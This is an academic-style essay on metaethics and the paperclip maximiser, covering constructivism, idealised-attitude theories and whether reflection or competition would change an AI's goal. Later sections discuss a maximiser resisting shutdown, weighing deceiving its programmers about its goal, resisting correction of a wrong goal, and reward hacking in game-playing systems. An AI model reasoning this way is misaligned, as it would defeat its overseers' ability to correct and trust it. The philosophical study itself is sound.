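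Street could accept that an Indy who chooses Tuesday is very strange and still deny that he has made a mistake. Chappell's view that he has made one rests on our intuitions about the case. But Chappell has found a limit to defending eccentrics by describing them more fully. The extra detail made Indy seem reasonable by giving him a familiar motive, avoiding suffering. More detail about the maximiser can't do the same, because we have stipulated that it has no familiar motive.

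Street also used the eccentrics to argue against realism. If there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, she argued, we are probably as bad at recognising them as Caligula and the grass-counter are, and having the right values would be like winning a lottery. Another post on Chappell's blog, *Moral Lottery* (2011), answers that the comparison works only if every possible set of values is about equally likely to be the true one. We give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how lotteries work, but we have no similar reason to give paperclips the same odds as happiness. Street could respond that our confidence in happiness comes from the same evolutionary causes as our other values, so it can't show that those causes led us to the truth. The strength of the lottery argument therefore depends on whether we may use our values to judge their own reliability.

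### Constructivism about reasons

Street's verdict on the eccentrics follows from her theory of reasons, which she calls metaethical constructivism. Metaethics is the study of what moral and evaluative claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. As Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Street's theory treats reasons as basic, so claims about what is good, just or obligatory are all ultimately claims about reasons. An agent's standpoint consists of everything the agent values or takes to be a reason. A fact is a reason for the agent to do something if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements, given the non-evaluative facts.

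Greif compares this with John Rawls's example of a series of fair bets. Any resulting distribution of money is fair, because the only test is whether the gamblers followed the procedure. Similarly, Street has no independent test for the reasons that come out of scrutiny.

Scrutiny still needs rules, and if those rules were truths about how we ought to value things, the theory would depend on a standard that nobody's attitudes had created. Street avoids this problem by arguing that the rules only describe what valuing is. Suppose Joe says that he must be home before midnight, knows that he can get there only by the last train, and insists that he has no reason at all to catch it. Street would say that Joe doesn't really judge that he must be home, much as a "parent" with no children is not a parent. Similarly, nobody can judge that she has a reason to do something and also that she has no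 reason to do it.

These rules allow almost any aim. Street imagines two simple organisms, one that values only survival and one that values only its own death. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has reason to leave it alone and the second has reason to eat it. This is true even if neither knows the plant is poisonous, so an agent can be wrong about its reasons.

The maximiser is a far more capable version of these organisms. If it is about to build a factory on ground that will collapse, it has reason to build elsewhere, whatever it believes. Street holds that an organism's only value is neither correct nor incorrect, because the organism has no other values to test it against. On this view, the maximiser has reason to build factories, but its desire for paperclips is neither correct nor incorrect. Greif notes in passing that it is an open question whether an agent can go wrong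 by the standard of such a value.

The devoted maximiser wants paperclips and also wants, as an end in itself, to be an agent that wants paperclips. The second value supports the first, so its desire for paperclips would seem to withstand scrutiny and count as correct. It is odd that so small an addition makes this difference. A constructivist can reply that "correct" here means only that an agent's values support one another, which makes the result less odd but also makes correctness less of an achievement.

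In Street's theory, an agent's reasons depend on that agent's own values, no matter who is speaking. This matches the reading of Lewis's "we" in which the word refers to the agent being assessed, and it means a human and a maximiser can agree about what the maximiser has reason to do. Street calls her constructivism Humean because she accepts that agents who start with very different values may end up with very different reasons. But Kantian constructivists hope to show that every agent who values anything is committed to some of the same moral conclusions.

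### Greif's objections

Conflicts between values cause constructivism the most trouble. A smoker, for example, may value both his long-term health and the pleasure of smoking. He should conclude that he has reason to stop if he begins with health, and reason to continue if he begins with pleasure. Street says that he should begin with whatever he values more strongly, because his strongest values are most truly his own. Greif replies that this rule is not part of what valuing is, because someone who begins with a weaker value still values things, even if he does it badly. Greif also asks what the rule would imply for a closeted lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection, and other values that are each weaker but may be stronger together. The idea of valuing is too vague to settle this. Greif concludes that constructivists must either leave many ordinary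 questions unanswered or add assumptions about how people ought to value things, which the theory was meant to avoid.

A constructivist could say that valuing health more than smoking partly consists in usually choosing health when the two conflict. The ranking would then come from the smoker's own standpoint, and she could hold it despite occasional lapses. This doesn't explain how to add up several weaker values. Where nothing in a person's standpoint settles a conflict between her values, a constructivist would have to accept that there is no fact about what she has most reason to do. That would be a considerable concession if such conflicts are as common as Greif thinks. The maximiser avoids the problem because it has only one goal and so has nothing to rank.

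A related objection concerns mistakes about one's own values. Street says a smoker can underestimate how important his health is to him. Greif imagines that the smoker, fully aware of this, says "To hell with it!" and decides to go on smoking indefinitely. Greif thinks constructivism provides no way to determine whether the smoker has acted against his values or changed them. If it doesn't, he argues, constructivists aren't entitled to say the smoker made a mistake.

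Greif draws this conclusion too quickly. Even if there is a fact about whether someone has changed his values, we may be unable to tell, and later evidence can help. If the smoker hides his cigarettes from himself the next morning, he probably still cares about his health. We might not need such evidence for the maximiser. If its designers wrote its goal in a particular part of its program, we could look there to see whether the goal had changed.

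Greif also argues that constructivism is a form of relativism, in which reasons vary from one individual to another, rather than a new position. On this view, we can't ask whether it is wrong to torture children for fun without specifying whose standpoint we mean. A coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture, and Greif infers that his conduct would be right. According to a reader's comment on a post by the blogger exapologist (2013), Street's answer to the Caligula case is that moral reasons may differ from the reasons an agent has overall. Caligula could then have most reason to do something morally wrong, so Greif's inference fails. But if every moral claim is a claim about reasons, Street still has to explain which reasons are the moral ones and whose standpoint they come from. The charges of relativism and lack of novelty are less damaging, because Street openly accepts that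 reasons depend on standpoints, and a theory can be true without being new.

Street extends her account to reasons for belief. Greif points out that one person might then have reason to believe constructivism while another does not. Reasons for belief may vary less than this suggests, because agents with very different goals need many of the same true beliefs. A doctor and a maximiser both need to know how steel behaves. But this argument doesn't apply to metaethical theories, which make no difference to how many paperclips anyone can produce.

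In another of Greif's cases, Alex deeply regrets having once been a member of the Ku Klux Klan. Suppose he was not misinformed as a member and had no other values that counted strongly against his racism. On Street's theory, he then had no conclusive reason to leave, so Greif argues that the theory implies his regret is mistaken. Greif adds that, for the same reason, it implies that nobody could correctly judge a future self with very different values, or decide whether to become that person.

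The point about the future seems wrong. Whether I now have reason to become someone else depends on my present standpoint, even if that future person will judge by different standards. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has strong reason to avoid becoming an agent that wants staples. Regret is harder to explain. A constructivist can say that Alex now has reason to feel horror at what he did and to make amends, but most people who feel such regret also think they should have acted differently at the time. Street can agree with them only if they already had some reason to act differently.

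Greif's last objection is that mistakes can change what is right. If someone wrongly concludes that she should give up one of her values and then gives it up, her standpoint changes and so do her reasons. After several such mistakes, she may have reason to do almost the opposite of what she did before. Some dependence on past mistakes is harmless, since a person who foolishly sells her house now has reason to look for somewhere to live. But in Greif's case, the mistake changes the person's standard as well as her circumstances. Street already accepts, however, that our standards come from causes, such as evolution, that did not aim at getting them right, and a mistake in reasoning is one more such cause. Street's theory does imply that once the value is gone, the person has nothing to correct, which is hard to accept.

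### The fight over an empty planet

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this way of thinking to a maximiser in his essay *Subjectivism and moral authority* (2021). He stipulates that its psychology is rich enough for us to say that it cares about paperclips and sees them as something to bring about. It would keep its goal even after exhaustive reflection and with a perfect understanding of every fact that isn't itself about value. A human would still care about things like love, beauty and understanding after the same process. Carlsmith also supposes, as subjectivists do, that no independent truth about value makes either of them right.

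Carlsmith then has the human and the maximiser arrive at an empty planet. The human wants to build a utopia there, and the maximiser wants to turn the planet into paperclips. Neither will share, trade or compromise, so they fight. Carlsmith says that, seen impartially, this fight is no different from one between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser. Each side tries to impose its will on the other, and nothing in the universe makes one side's goal better than the other's.

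The comparison shows what subjectivism implies but does not support it, because Carlsmith stipulates that nothing in the story has independent value. A realist would deny that the two fights are alike. The likeness also depends on both sides refusing to compromise. A human who offered half the planet to a maximiser that wanted all of it would be behaving differently from the maximiser, and many cooperative agents could object to the maximiser's behaviour whatever their own values.

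The symmetry also gives a human no reason to be neutral. The two sides look alike only from a point of view that sets aside everything anyone cares about, and nobody makes decisions from that point of view. Someone who cares about the people who might live on the planet has strong reason to side with utopia. If subjectivism is true, she has to give up only the belief that something besides the concerns of people like her supports her choice.

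### Command and counsel

Carlsmith uses a human case to show what people may find missing from subjectivism. Some bored men go into an alley, find a homeless man they dislike, and beat him for fun. Carlsmith imagines coming across them and saying "Stop". He would feel that he had the authority to make them stop, and that this authority came from something deeper than his own will. He would be doing more than reporting his dislike of what they are doing, threatening them, or telling them that they would regret it if they understood it better.

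Carlsmith explains this with a distinction between command and counsel, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall takes from Thomas Hobbes. If you are standing on my foot, I can offer counsel by telling you that, by your own standards, the world would be better if you moved. I can also command you to get off, and I usually have the authority to do so. Subjectivists often criticise wrongdoers for being mistaken by their own standards. One subjectivist told Carlsmith that the Nazis really wanted physical and emotional security, and pursued it in a very confused way. Carlsmith doubts that our condemnation of the Nazis depends on such a claim. The claim would also be false of a coherent Caligula.

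Even when the claim is true, it justifies only advising the person. Suppose Bob refuses cancer treatment that he would choose if he thought clearly. He may be making a terrible mistake, but that does not usually entitle others to order him to have it.

Carlsmith also doubts that the lack of objective value explains why subjectivism leaves out authority. Suppose a simple utilitarianism is objectively correct, and we should maximise pleasure. A utilitarian who meets a maximiser can truthfully tell it that it ought to maximise pleasure, but this is still only advice. Carlsmith sees no obvious step from being right about value to being entitled to command. A realist could add facts about obligation to her theory, and Carlsmith allows that realism gives her more resources than subjectivism does. But she would still have to explain what makes an obligation binding, as a subjectivist would.

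Carlsmith tentatively suggests that authority comes partly from norms that a wide range of cooperative agents have strong reason to adopt and enforce, whatever else they care about. When he tells the men to stop, he treats them as members of a community bound by these norms. He admits that this doesn't capture his whole reaction, since the beating strikes him as simply and absolutely wrong. The suggestion also covers only agents with reason to cooperate, and a maximiser that could take the whole planet without a fight might have none. A reader of the essay proposed more simply that "Stop" relies on values the speaker and listener share. If a copy of myself told me to stop, I would probably obey before hearing why, because I would assume she had a reason I would accept. On this account, a human can address the men in the alley in a way that she can't address a maximiser.

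### Full-information accounts of a person's good

Carlsmith and Street describe most of these agents as already coherent. Real people have confused and conflicting attitudes, so attitude-based theories usually appeal to what people would want if they knew more. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, but is dehydrated and would feel worse if he drank it. A version of Lonnie who knew all the relevant facts would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. According to Railton, a person's good is whatever a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her to want in her actual situation. Philosophers call such theories full-information accounts.

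The account is straightforward to apply to a maximiser. A fully informed maximiser might want its less informed self to switch to a cheaper alloy, but it would still judge the alloy by the number of paperclips it yields. The account is harder to apply to humans, because new information can change what they want for its own sake.

David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), argued that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she represents them. A table of casualties and a film of one casualty may both be accurate, and there is no single complete way to present the facts. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel, who defends attitude-based theories himself, questioned whether one person could know what all her possible lives would be like. A sheltered life may partly consist in not knowing about the alternatives, so someone who remembers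 living in many other ways can't experience it as the sheltered person would. We could make her forget each life before she tried the next, but it is unclear how she would compare them once all the memories returned.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that what we notice and feel depends on our characters. An adviser who had taken in every possible point of view might no longer have the character of the person she was advising. Even if the two still counted as the same person, the one receiving the advice might reasonably ask why she should follow the adviser's preferences.

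In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why a theory of value should appeal to idealised attitudes rather than actual ones. If we want to know the time, we trust someone with a good watch and a clear view of it because those conditions help him get the time right, and the time doesn't depend on his opinion. People who think that attitudes make things valuable can't defend idealisation this way, since on their view there is no independent truth for the idealised attitudes to track. Enoch argued that they then have no principled reason to prefer idealised attitudes, and that choosing an idealisation because it gives the answers we like would be ad hoc.

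Part of the answer is that information helps us get what we already want. In Bernard Williams's example, a man who mistakes petrol for gin doesn't want to drink petrol, and we can correct his mistake without assuming any independent truth about value. This is enough to justify idealising the maximiser. But people who idealise human attitudes usually also expect idealisation to settle what a person should want for its own sake when her attitudes conflict, and the petrol example doesn't justify that.

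### Choosing among idealisations

Carlsmith develops this problem in another essay, *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He suggests that taking in full information would require a mind more like a galaxy-sized computer than a slightly better-educated human. He imagines meeting a version of himself with such a mind. Its favourite world consists of tiny mirrored machines reflecting light in patterns that it can't explain to him, although it says they are a bit like happiness. It thinks the patterns are probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but the other version warns him that this would be an enormous mistake. He would come to agree if he went through the same process. He can't tell whether the other version has discovered something precious through that process or become as alien as a paperclip maximiser.

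Smaller changes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel containing no false claims or errors of logic reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. She may reasonably regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing before she reads it, even though she would think afterwards that it had taught her something. If there were an independent truth about egoism, we could ask whether the novel brought readers closer to it. Attitude-based theorists have to distinguish learning from corruption in some other way.

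One option is to look for a single correct procedure that doesn't depend on what the person wants. Full information is the obvious candidate because it leaves out no relevant fact, but the order in which she learns things may affect the conclusions she reaches, and she must still decide how to weigh her conflicting desires. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. However, the facts don't determine how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. If we use the standards that work in science, we need to explain why they also suit questions on which there is no independent truth.

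Theorists could instead let the person's actual attitudes determine the procedure. She might want her ideal self to be kinder, or to think things over calmly. But people are often as uncertain about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Treating her views about reflection as final also puts them beyond criticism, even though she might reject her preferred method after learning that it would make her give up something she loved. And it is unclear why a desire not to feel spite should count for more than the spiteful desire, since both are desires.

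Using her idealised attitudes to choose the procedure is circular, because we would already need a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. Carlsmith compares it to defining the best voting system as the one the best voting system would select. We could require only that an agent endorse the procedure after undergoing it, but almost any procedure could meet that requirement. Someone who brainwashed a human into wanting only paperclips could also make the human regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

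Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose what is valuable for Carlsmith is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with other copies approving each step. He would then wonder why not use a hundred copies, or have someone check the checkers. In ordinary life we stop checking when it takes too much time or effort, but here the outcome of the checking is supposed to determine what is valuable for him, so stopping at any particular point looks arbitrary.

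These differences may matter little in practice. Many procedures might reach the same result, and those that don't may still agree on a good deal. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible ideal version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do that. Vague concepts can also be useful, and people can be bald even though nobody can say how many hairs it takes to stop being bald. This is a reasonable defence of idealisation as a source of advice, but a less convincing defence of it as an account of what makes things valuable, since the procedures may disagree about the choices on which a person most needs an answer.

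### A better fit for the maximiser

Carlsmith contrasts humans with a maximiser whose programmers wrote its goal in a fixed place in its design. We could increase its knowledge and intelligence without changing the goal, then check that we had succeeded. We would not need to ask which of many possible reflective selves was the real one. If such an agent is possible, attitude-based theories with an idealisation fit it better than they fit us, because they imply a fairly definite answer about what is valuable for the maximiser but may imply several answers or none for a human.

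A simple goal reduces the number of conflicts that reflection has to resolve, but it does not guarantee a single outcome. A maximiser that does not fully understand its goal, such as one that has not settled whether plastic clips count, still has to choose how to make the goal more exact, and different methods might give different results. It may also have to decide whether to prefer a guaranteed million clips to a small chance of a trillion. And if its goal were spread through its whole way of thinking, as ours seem to be, we might be unable to make it more intelligent without changing the goal.

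A theory of value that works best for an agent whose goal hardly anyone thinks worth pursuing has a serious problem if it is supposed to tell humans what is valuable for them, because it has least to offer where people need it most. The problem is not serious if the maximiser's values are only more definite than ours, since that doesn't make them more important. A train timetable is more definite than most people's plans for their lives, but nobody concludes that punctual trains matter more than those lives.

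Carlsmith concludes that humans partly have to create their values by choosing, since neither the world nor any hypothetical self can do it for them. A friend of his worried that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. A critic could object that the friend would need some basis for rejecting it, and that the other attitudes supplying that basis are also just facts about him. A maximiser would have an easier decision. If it discovered that some course of reflection would make it want staples, it would avoid that course, because following it would mean fewer paperclips.

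## Arguments over whether reflection would change the maximiser's goal

If what is valuable relative to an agent depends on what it would want after ideal reflection, then paperclips are valuable relative to the maximiser only if it would still want them after such reflection. Street and Carlsmith stipulate that such agents keep their goals. If no agent could keep such a goal, a maximiser that thought hard enough would come to want something else, and attitude-based theorists would not have to say that paperclips are valuable relative to anyone.

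### Why an agent would protect its goal

An agent that considers changing its final goal has only its present goal to judge the change by. A paperclip maximiser would therefore refuse to become a staple maximiser, because it would expect the change to lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks almost any capable agent has this kind of reason to prevent changes to its final goals. The reason doesn't extend to goals it adopts only as means. A maximiser that planned to mine iron would drop the plan as soon as it found a metal that let it make more paperclips.

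Bostrom accepts that an agent may sometimes have reason to change its goal. It may delete part of the goal if that part takes up memory and will almost never affect a decision. It may want, as an end in itself, to have a certain goal, although in a devoted paperclip maximiser this desire only strengthens its attachment to paperclips. Other agents may also treat it better if it changes its goal.

Bostrom's argument is about what the maximiser would choose, but reflection can change people who never chose to change. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung notes that a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goal but not want to. Idealising theories concern what it would want if it did reconsider. Some require the agent to endorse each step of its reflection, and for them Bostrom's argument is enough, since the maximiser wouldn't endorse a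 step that led away from paperclips. Others require only that the agent be fully informed. Under these, the argument works only with the further assumption that learning facts would not alter what the maximiser wants for its own sake.

Humans seem to revise their final goals, so a superintelligence might too. One of Dung's two replies to this argument is that only basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, count as final goals in humans. People don't lose these drives through reasoning. But this reply implies that people don't want love or justice for their own sakes, which few attitude-based theorists would accept.

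Dung also replies that an AI system may get its final goal from a process that its own reasoning doesn't affect. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score under a rule that its designers supply. It can become much better at earning the score while the rule stays the same. Some game-playing systems have learned to score well by moving in circles, and kept doing so even though the game wasn't meant to be played that way. Dung tentatively infers that the scoring rule acts as the system's final goal. If so, at least some agents could become more intelligent without becoming more critical of their final goals.

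### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that acts in a series of steps. In one version, the agent does something in the world at each step and also chooses which goal it will have at the next. They represent a goal as a utility function, a rule that scores what has happened so far from 0 to 1. The value of a future is then

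s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

where s₁ is the score at the next step, s₂ the score at the step after that, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. If γ is 0.9, a perfect score at every step adds up to 10.

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goal it will have then. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal but predicts that modifying itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but correctly predicts that a modified self would act differently.

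Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maximiser scores 0.6 at every step while it pursues paperclips. It could instead rewrite its goal so that every outcome scores 1. It would then have no reason to make paperclips, and let us say that it would make none. With γ at 0.9, and counting from the step after the change, the agents value their options like this:

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Result |
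|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites the goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent can never do better, by its own measure, than to give every outcome the top score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may accidentally wreck itself. If a realistic agent starts by acting optimally for its original goal, every later version will too. It may still alter itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that don't make it worse at achieving that goal.

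Only the realistic agent does well, but the measure of success is the original goal, and Everitt and colleagues admit that the agent succeeds almost by definition. The other two results are more informative because they show that skill at maximising is not enough to keep a goal stable. The agent must also foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its current goal. The paperclip maximiser in philosophers' examples meets both conditions. It wants there to be paperclips, whereas a hedonistic agent wants its later selves to give high scores.

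Goal stability is a problem for designers who give an agent the wrong goal, because a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it.

### When a new goal would yield more paperclips

Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes doesn't depend on changes to its goal, so nobody in their model can respond to such a change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe cases in which others do respond. In their opening story, programmers discover that their paperclip maximiser has reached roughly human intelligence and consider switching it off. Promising to look after them wouldn't help, because they would probably realise that its unchanged goal would lead it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So the maximiser rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

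The maximiser could expect to make more paperclips by adopting the mixed goal. Suppose it would make a million paperclips if it kept its original goal and stayed on, but the probability that the programmers would leave it on is only 10%. It could then expect to make 100,000. With the mixed goal, it would make half a million if left on, and the probability of being left on would be 90%. It could then expect to make 450,000, so by its original standard it should change.

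If the programmers can inspect the maximiser's goal, it can convince them that the goal has changed only by really changing it, not by pretending. Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent will usually want to change its goal only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe what it wants. On the invented numbers, the maximiser would do better to pretend if it could fool the programmers more than 45% of the time. A more intelligent maximiser might manage that, so the goal it ends up with may depend on its intelligence.

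Miller and colleagues regard this as a counterexample to what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence in any given environment. (The strong form in the LessWrong entry is a different claim.) They accept the weaker thesis that each combination is possible in some environment. A maximiser far more powerful than everything around it would not need anyone's cooperation and would probably keep its goal.

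Several changes in a row can ruin the original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, each agreeing to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants no paperclips to exist, although it consented to both changes. It could have prevented this by including in its mixed goal a strong aversion to any later change that was worse by the original standard, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

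The maximiser does not discover anything wrong with wanting paperclips in any of these cases. It resembles someone who needs her job and so takes a drug that will make her love her employer. An idealising theory should not treat the new desire as the result of good reflection, but some theories come close to doing so. A fully informed maximiser would want its actual self to care about the programmers, because this would yield more paperclips. Taken literally, Railton's full-information account therefore makes the programmers' happiness part of the maximiser's good before the maximiser cares about them. The natural repair is to count only what the informed version wants for its own sake, which is still paperclips.

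### From a vague goal to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a maximiser might reason its way to ethics without any threat or bargain. He starts by claiming that most goals are vague. "Maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples, C-clamps or a clip 20 nanometres long would count. It also doesn't settle whether something is a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because all the paper, and everyone who might have used the clip, has been turned into paperclips. Programmers could answer only some of these questions in advance, so the maximiser would have to work out the rest.

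It is hard to explain how an agent could learn a final goal, a difficulty Petersen traces to Hume. If the maximiser revises its goal to meet some further standard, then that standard was its final goal all along. If it has no further standard, the revision is arbitrary and the maximiser has learned nothing. Petersen solves this by making coherence the standard. The agent looks for beliefs and aims that support one another, and it is willing to revise any of them. If it discovers that a certain material doesn't exist, for example, it stops aiming to make paperclips from it. Petersen compares this to Scrooge coming to prefer good cheer to money. We could say that Scrooge found a better means to happiness or that he learned what he really wanted, and Petersen sees no sharp line between the two.

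Petersen next argues that coherence must extend over time, because an agent that expects to fight its own future self is not reasoning coherently. For software, future selves may include copies and redesigned descendants, and a shared goal may unite them better than a shared body or memory does. So far Petersen relies on ideas he finds in Bostrom.

Petersen adds that coherence extends backwards. A maximiser that expects its successors to carry on its goals should see itself as carrying on the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers. It would ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist seeking revenge on an office supply shop, she had predecessors too, and the maximiser would find no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. It would end up seeking coherence among the goals of all creatures, which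 he thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The step from the maximiser's successors back to its designers is the hardest to accept. The maximiser wants its successors to share its goal because they will then make more paperclips, but serving its designers' purposes has no such benefit. A woman who learns that her parents had her so that she would run the family farm can still prefer medicine without being incoherent. Petersen could answer that she already knows what she wants, whereas the maximiser has to consult its designers to find out what "paperclip" means. That is a fair answer if the maximiser wants whatever its designers meant, but they would have had to give it that goal.

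Coherence could also lead an agent that isn't sure what counts as a paperclip to choose the reading that is easiest to satisfy and count every speck of iron. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, calls this danger "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the agent adjusts its wants to fit the facts. He compares it to deciding that grapes out of reach were probably sour. He also says that coherence needs existing aims to work on and that designers would have to choose those aims carefully, which leaves much less for coherence to achieve by itself.

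Everitt and colleagues also argue that if learning changes the goal itself, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, since its later selves would pursue something else. To avoid this, the maximiser would have to want whatever the right reading of its goal turns out to be, so that learning would change only its beliefs about the goal.

A maximiser that decided paperclips must be usable might still not become ethical. Petersen is right that it would be less dangerous, because it would need paper and perhaps people to clip it. But it could meet that need by breeding as many people as possible and forcing them to clip paper.

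Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. If an argument had six independent steps, each 82% likely to be true, the chance that all six were true would also be about 30%, so someone could find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

He also accepts that his argument doesn't apply to a maximiser whose goal is already exact. Designers might be able to specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely, and this might be enough of a goal for a superintelligence. He is inclined to doubt that this would be enough, since an agent that can pursue paperclips in countless ways may need a complicated idea of what it is pursuing.

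New knowledge could also unsettle an exact goal. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven and then discovers that there is no heaven. The maximiser might face a milder version of this problem if discoveries in physics led it to abandon the concepts its designers used to define its goal. It would have to translate the goal into new concepts, and more than one translation might fit. But it could choose between translations of "paperclip" without considering anyone else's interests. Under an idealising theory, an exact goal would therefore probably survive reflection largely intact, while a vague one might develop in several directions, most of them still about paperclips.

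### Mathematics and moral facts

Moral realists have another reason to expect the maximiser to change its goal. It would need to know a great deal of mathematics to fill a galaxy with factories, and mathematical facts can't be seen or touched. Some realists argue that a mind able to grasp these facts by reasoning could grasp moral facts in the same way, and would then realise that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Attitude-based theorists can't use this argument, because it assumes that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

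The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness. A maximiser has reason to correct false beliefs about geometry because they will make its factories fall down, but false beliefs about the worth of paperclips don't reduce the number it makes. Reasoning can also expose many mathematical errors by deriving a contradiction from them, but nobody has derived one from wanting only paperclips. Realists can reply that intelligence is general, and that a mind that reasons well about everything else is unlikely to fail only here. This may be a good reason to expect a maximiser to form true moral beliefs, but it would still have to act on them.

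In 2018 Olle Häggström, one of Miller's co-authors, examined an argument that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. This seems to follow if there are objective moral facts, if a superintelligence would know them, and if anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. The first claim is called moral realism and the last is called moral internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. He adds that realists are probably less likely than other philosophers to be internalists, so fewer specialists may hold both views than these figures suggest.

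Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically normal, and that other motives can outweigh this motivation. A maximiser could easily fail to meet these conditions. But Dung grants the strong version of internalism for the sake of argument and replies that it concerns what counts as a moral judgement.

An amoralist is someone who understands morality very well in theory but has no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that a professor of moral philosophy could be like this. They say that when she calls an act wrong she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she is only using the word as others use it. They would say the same about a maximiser that declares killing to be wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism limits how we may describe this maximiser, but it doesn't make it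 impossible or any less dangerous.

A realist could object that a mind incapable of genuine moral judgement lacks some knowledge, and so is not fully superintelligent. This objection makes moral insight part of the definition of superintelligence, so a maximiser could fail to meet the definition and still be better at engineering than any other agent.

### What could exist and what is likely to arise

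An intelligent paperclip maximiser could be possible but very unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people who defend the possibility and then draw conclusions about the likelihood. In value theory, the possibility is usually enough to test a theory. If a theory meant to cover every agent gives an implausible verdict about a maximiser, that counts against the theory even if nobody will ever build one. People deciding how to develop AI, however, need to know how likely such a maximiser is.

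Bostrom holds that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island, than one with human-like values. This claim goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, and Petersen's examples count against it, since even "paperclip" is hard to define. Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. If so, a system that became generally intelligent would tend to acquire some moral sensitivity. Dung replies that sensitivity is an ability and does not guarantee the corresponding goal. But he leaves open whether designers could train a system to handle a wide range of real tasks whatever scoring rule they used. If they couldn't, great ability would place some limits on goals.

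Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to AI systems based on language models. An agent that tried to calculate the results of every possible action would face more possibilities than any computer could examine (the frame problem). An agent therefore needs a sense of what is relevant, which Heylighen thinks language models absorb from human writing along with human values. His argument counts against an agent that works everything out from its goal alone. But a maximiser could use shortcuts, as people do, and it could learn what matters to people from their writing without caring about those things itself.

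The dispute in 2026 was about competition. An older essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, had compared giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. It argued that making useless paperclips puts an AI at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, so in time one of them will displace it. A 2026 post by lumpenspace, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, develops this idea. It accepts that pure reason can't compel a mind that starts from no assumptions, but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals directly involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open have a systematic advantage. If such a process has an end point, the post argues, it is the pursuit of intelligence itself rather than human morality or paperclips.

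Diverting even a small share of resources can matter a great deal over time. Suppose two agents would otherwise grow at the same rate, but one spends 1% of its resources on paperclips every year. After a century it will be about 37% the size of its rival. Critics of the post replied that a maximiser could spend everything on growth and start making paperclips only when it gained nothing more by waiting. Until then, it would act just like an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake. A defender answered that this assumes a mind that keeps means and ends separate. In a mind with many parts, the parts that grow more intelligent might develop drives of their own and bypass the part that holds the original goal.

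Critics also objected that the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, so evidence about which ones win does not count against it. This is correct, although a post's criticism of confident predictions about future AI can still be right. It is also uncertain how much competition there would be, since an agent that became dominant early might have no rivals to displace it.

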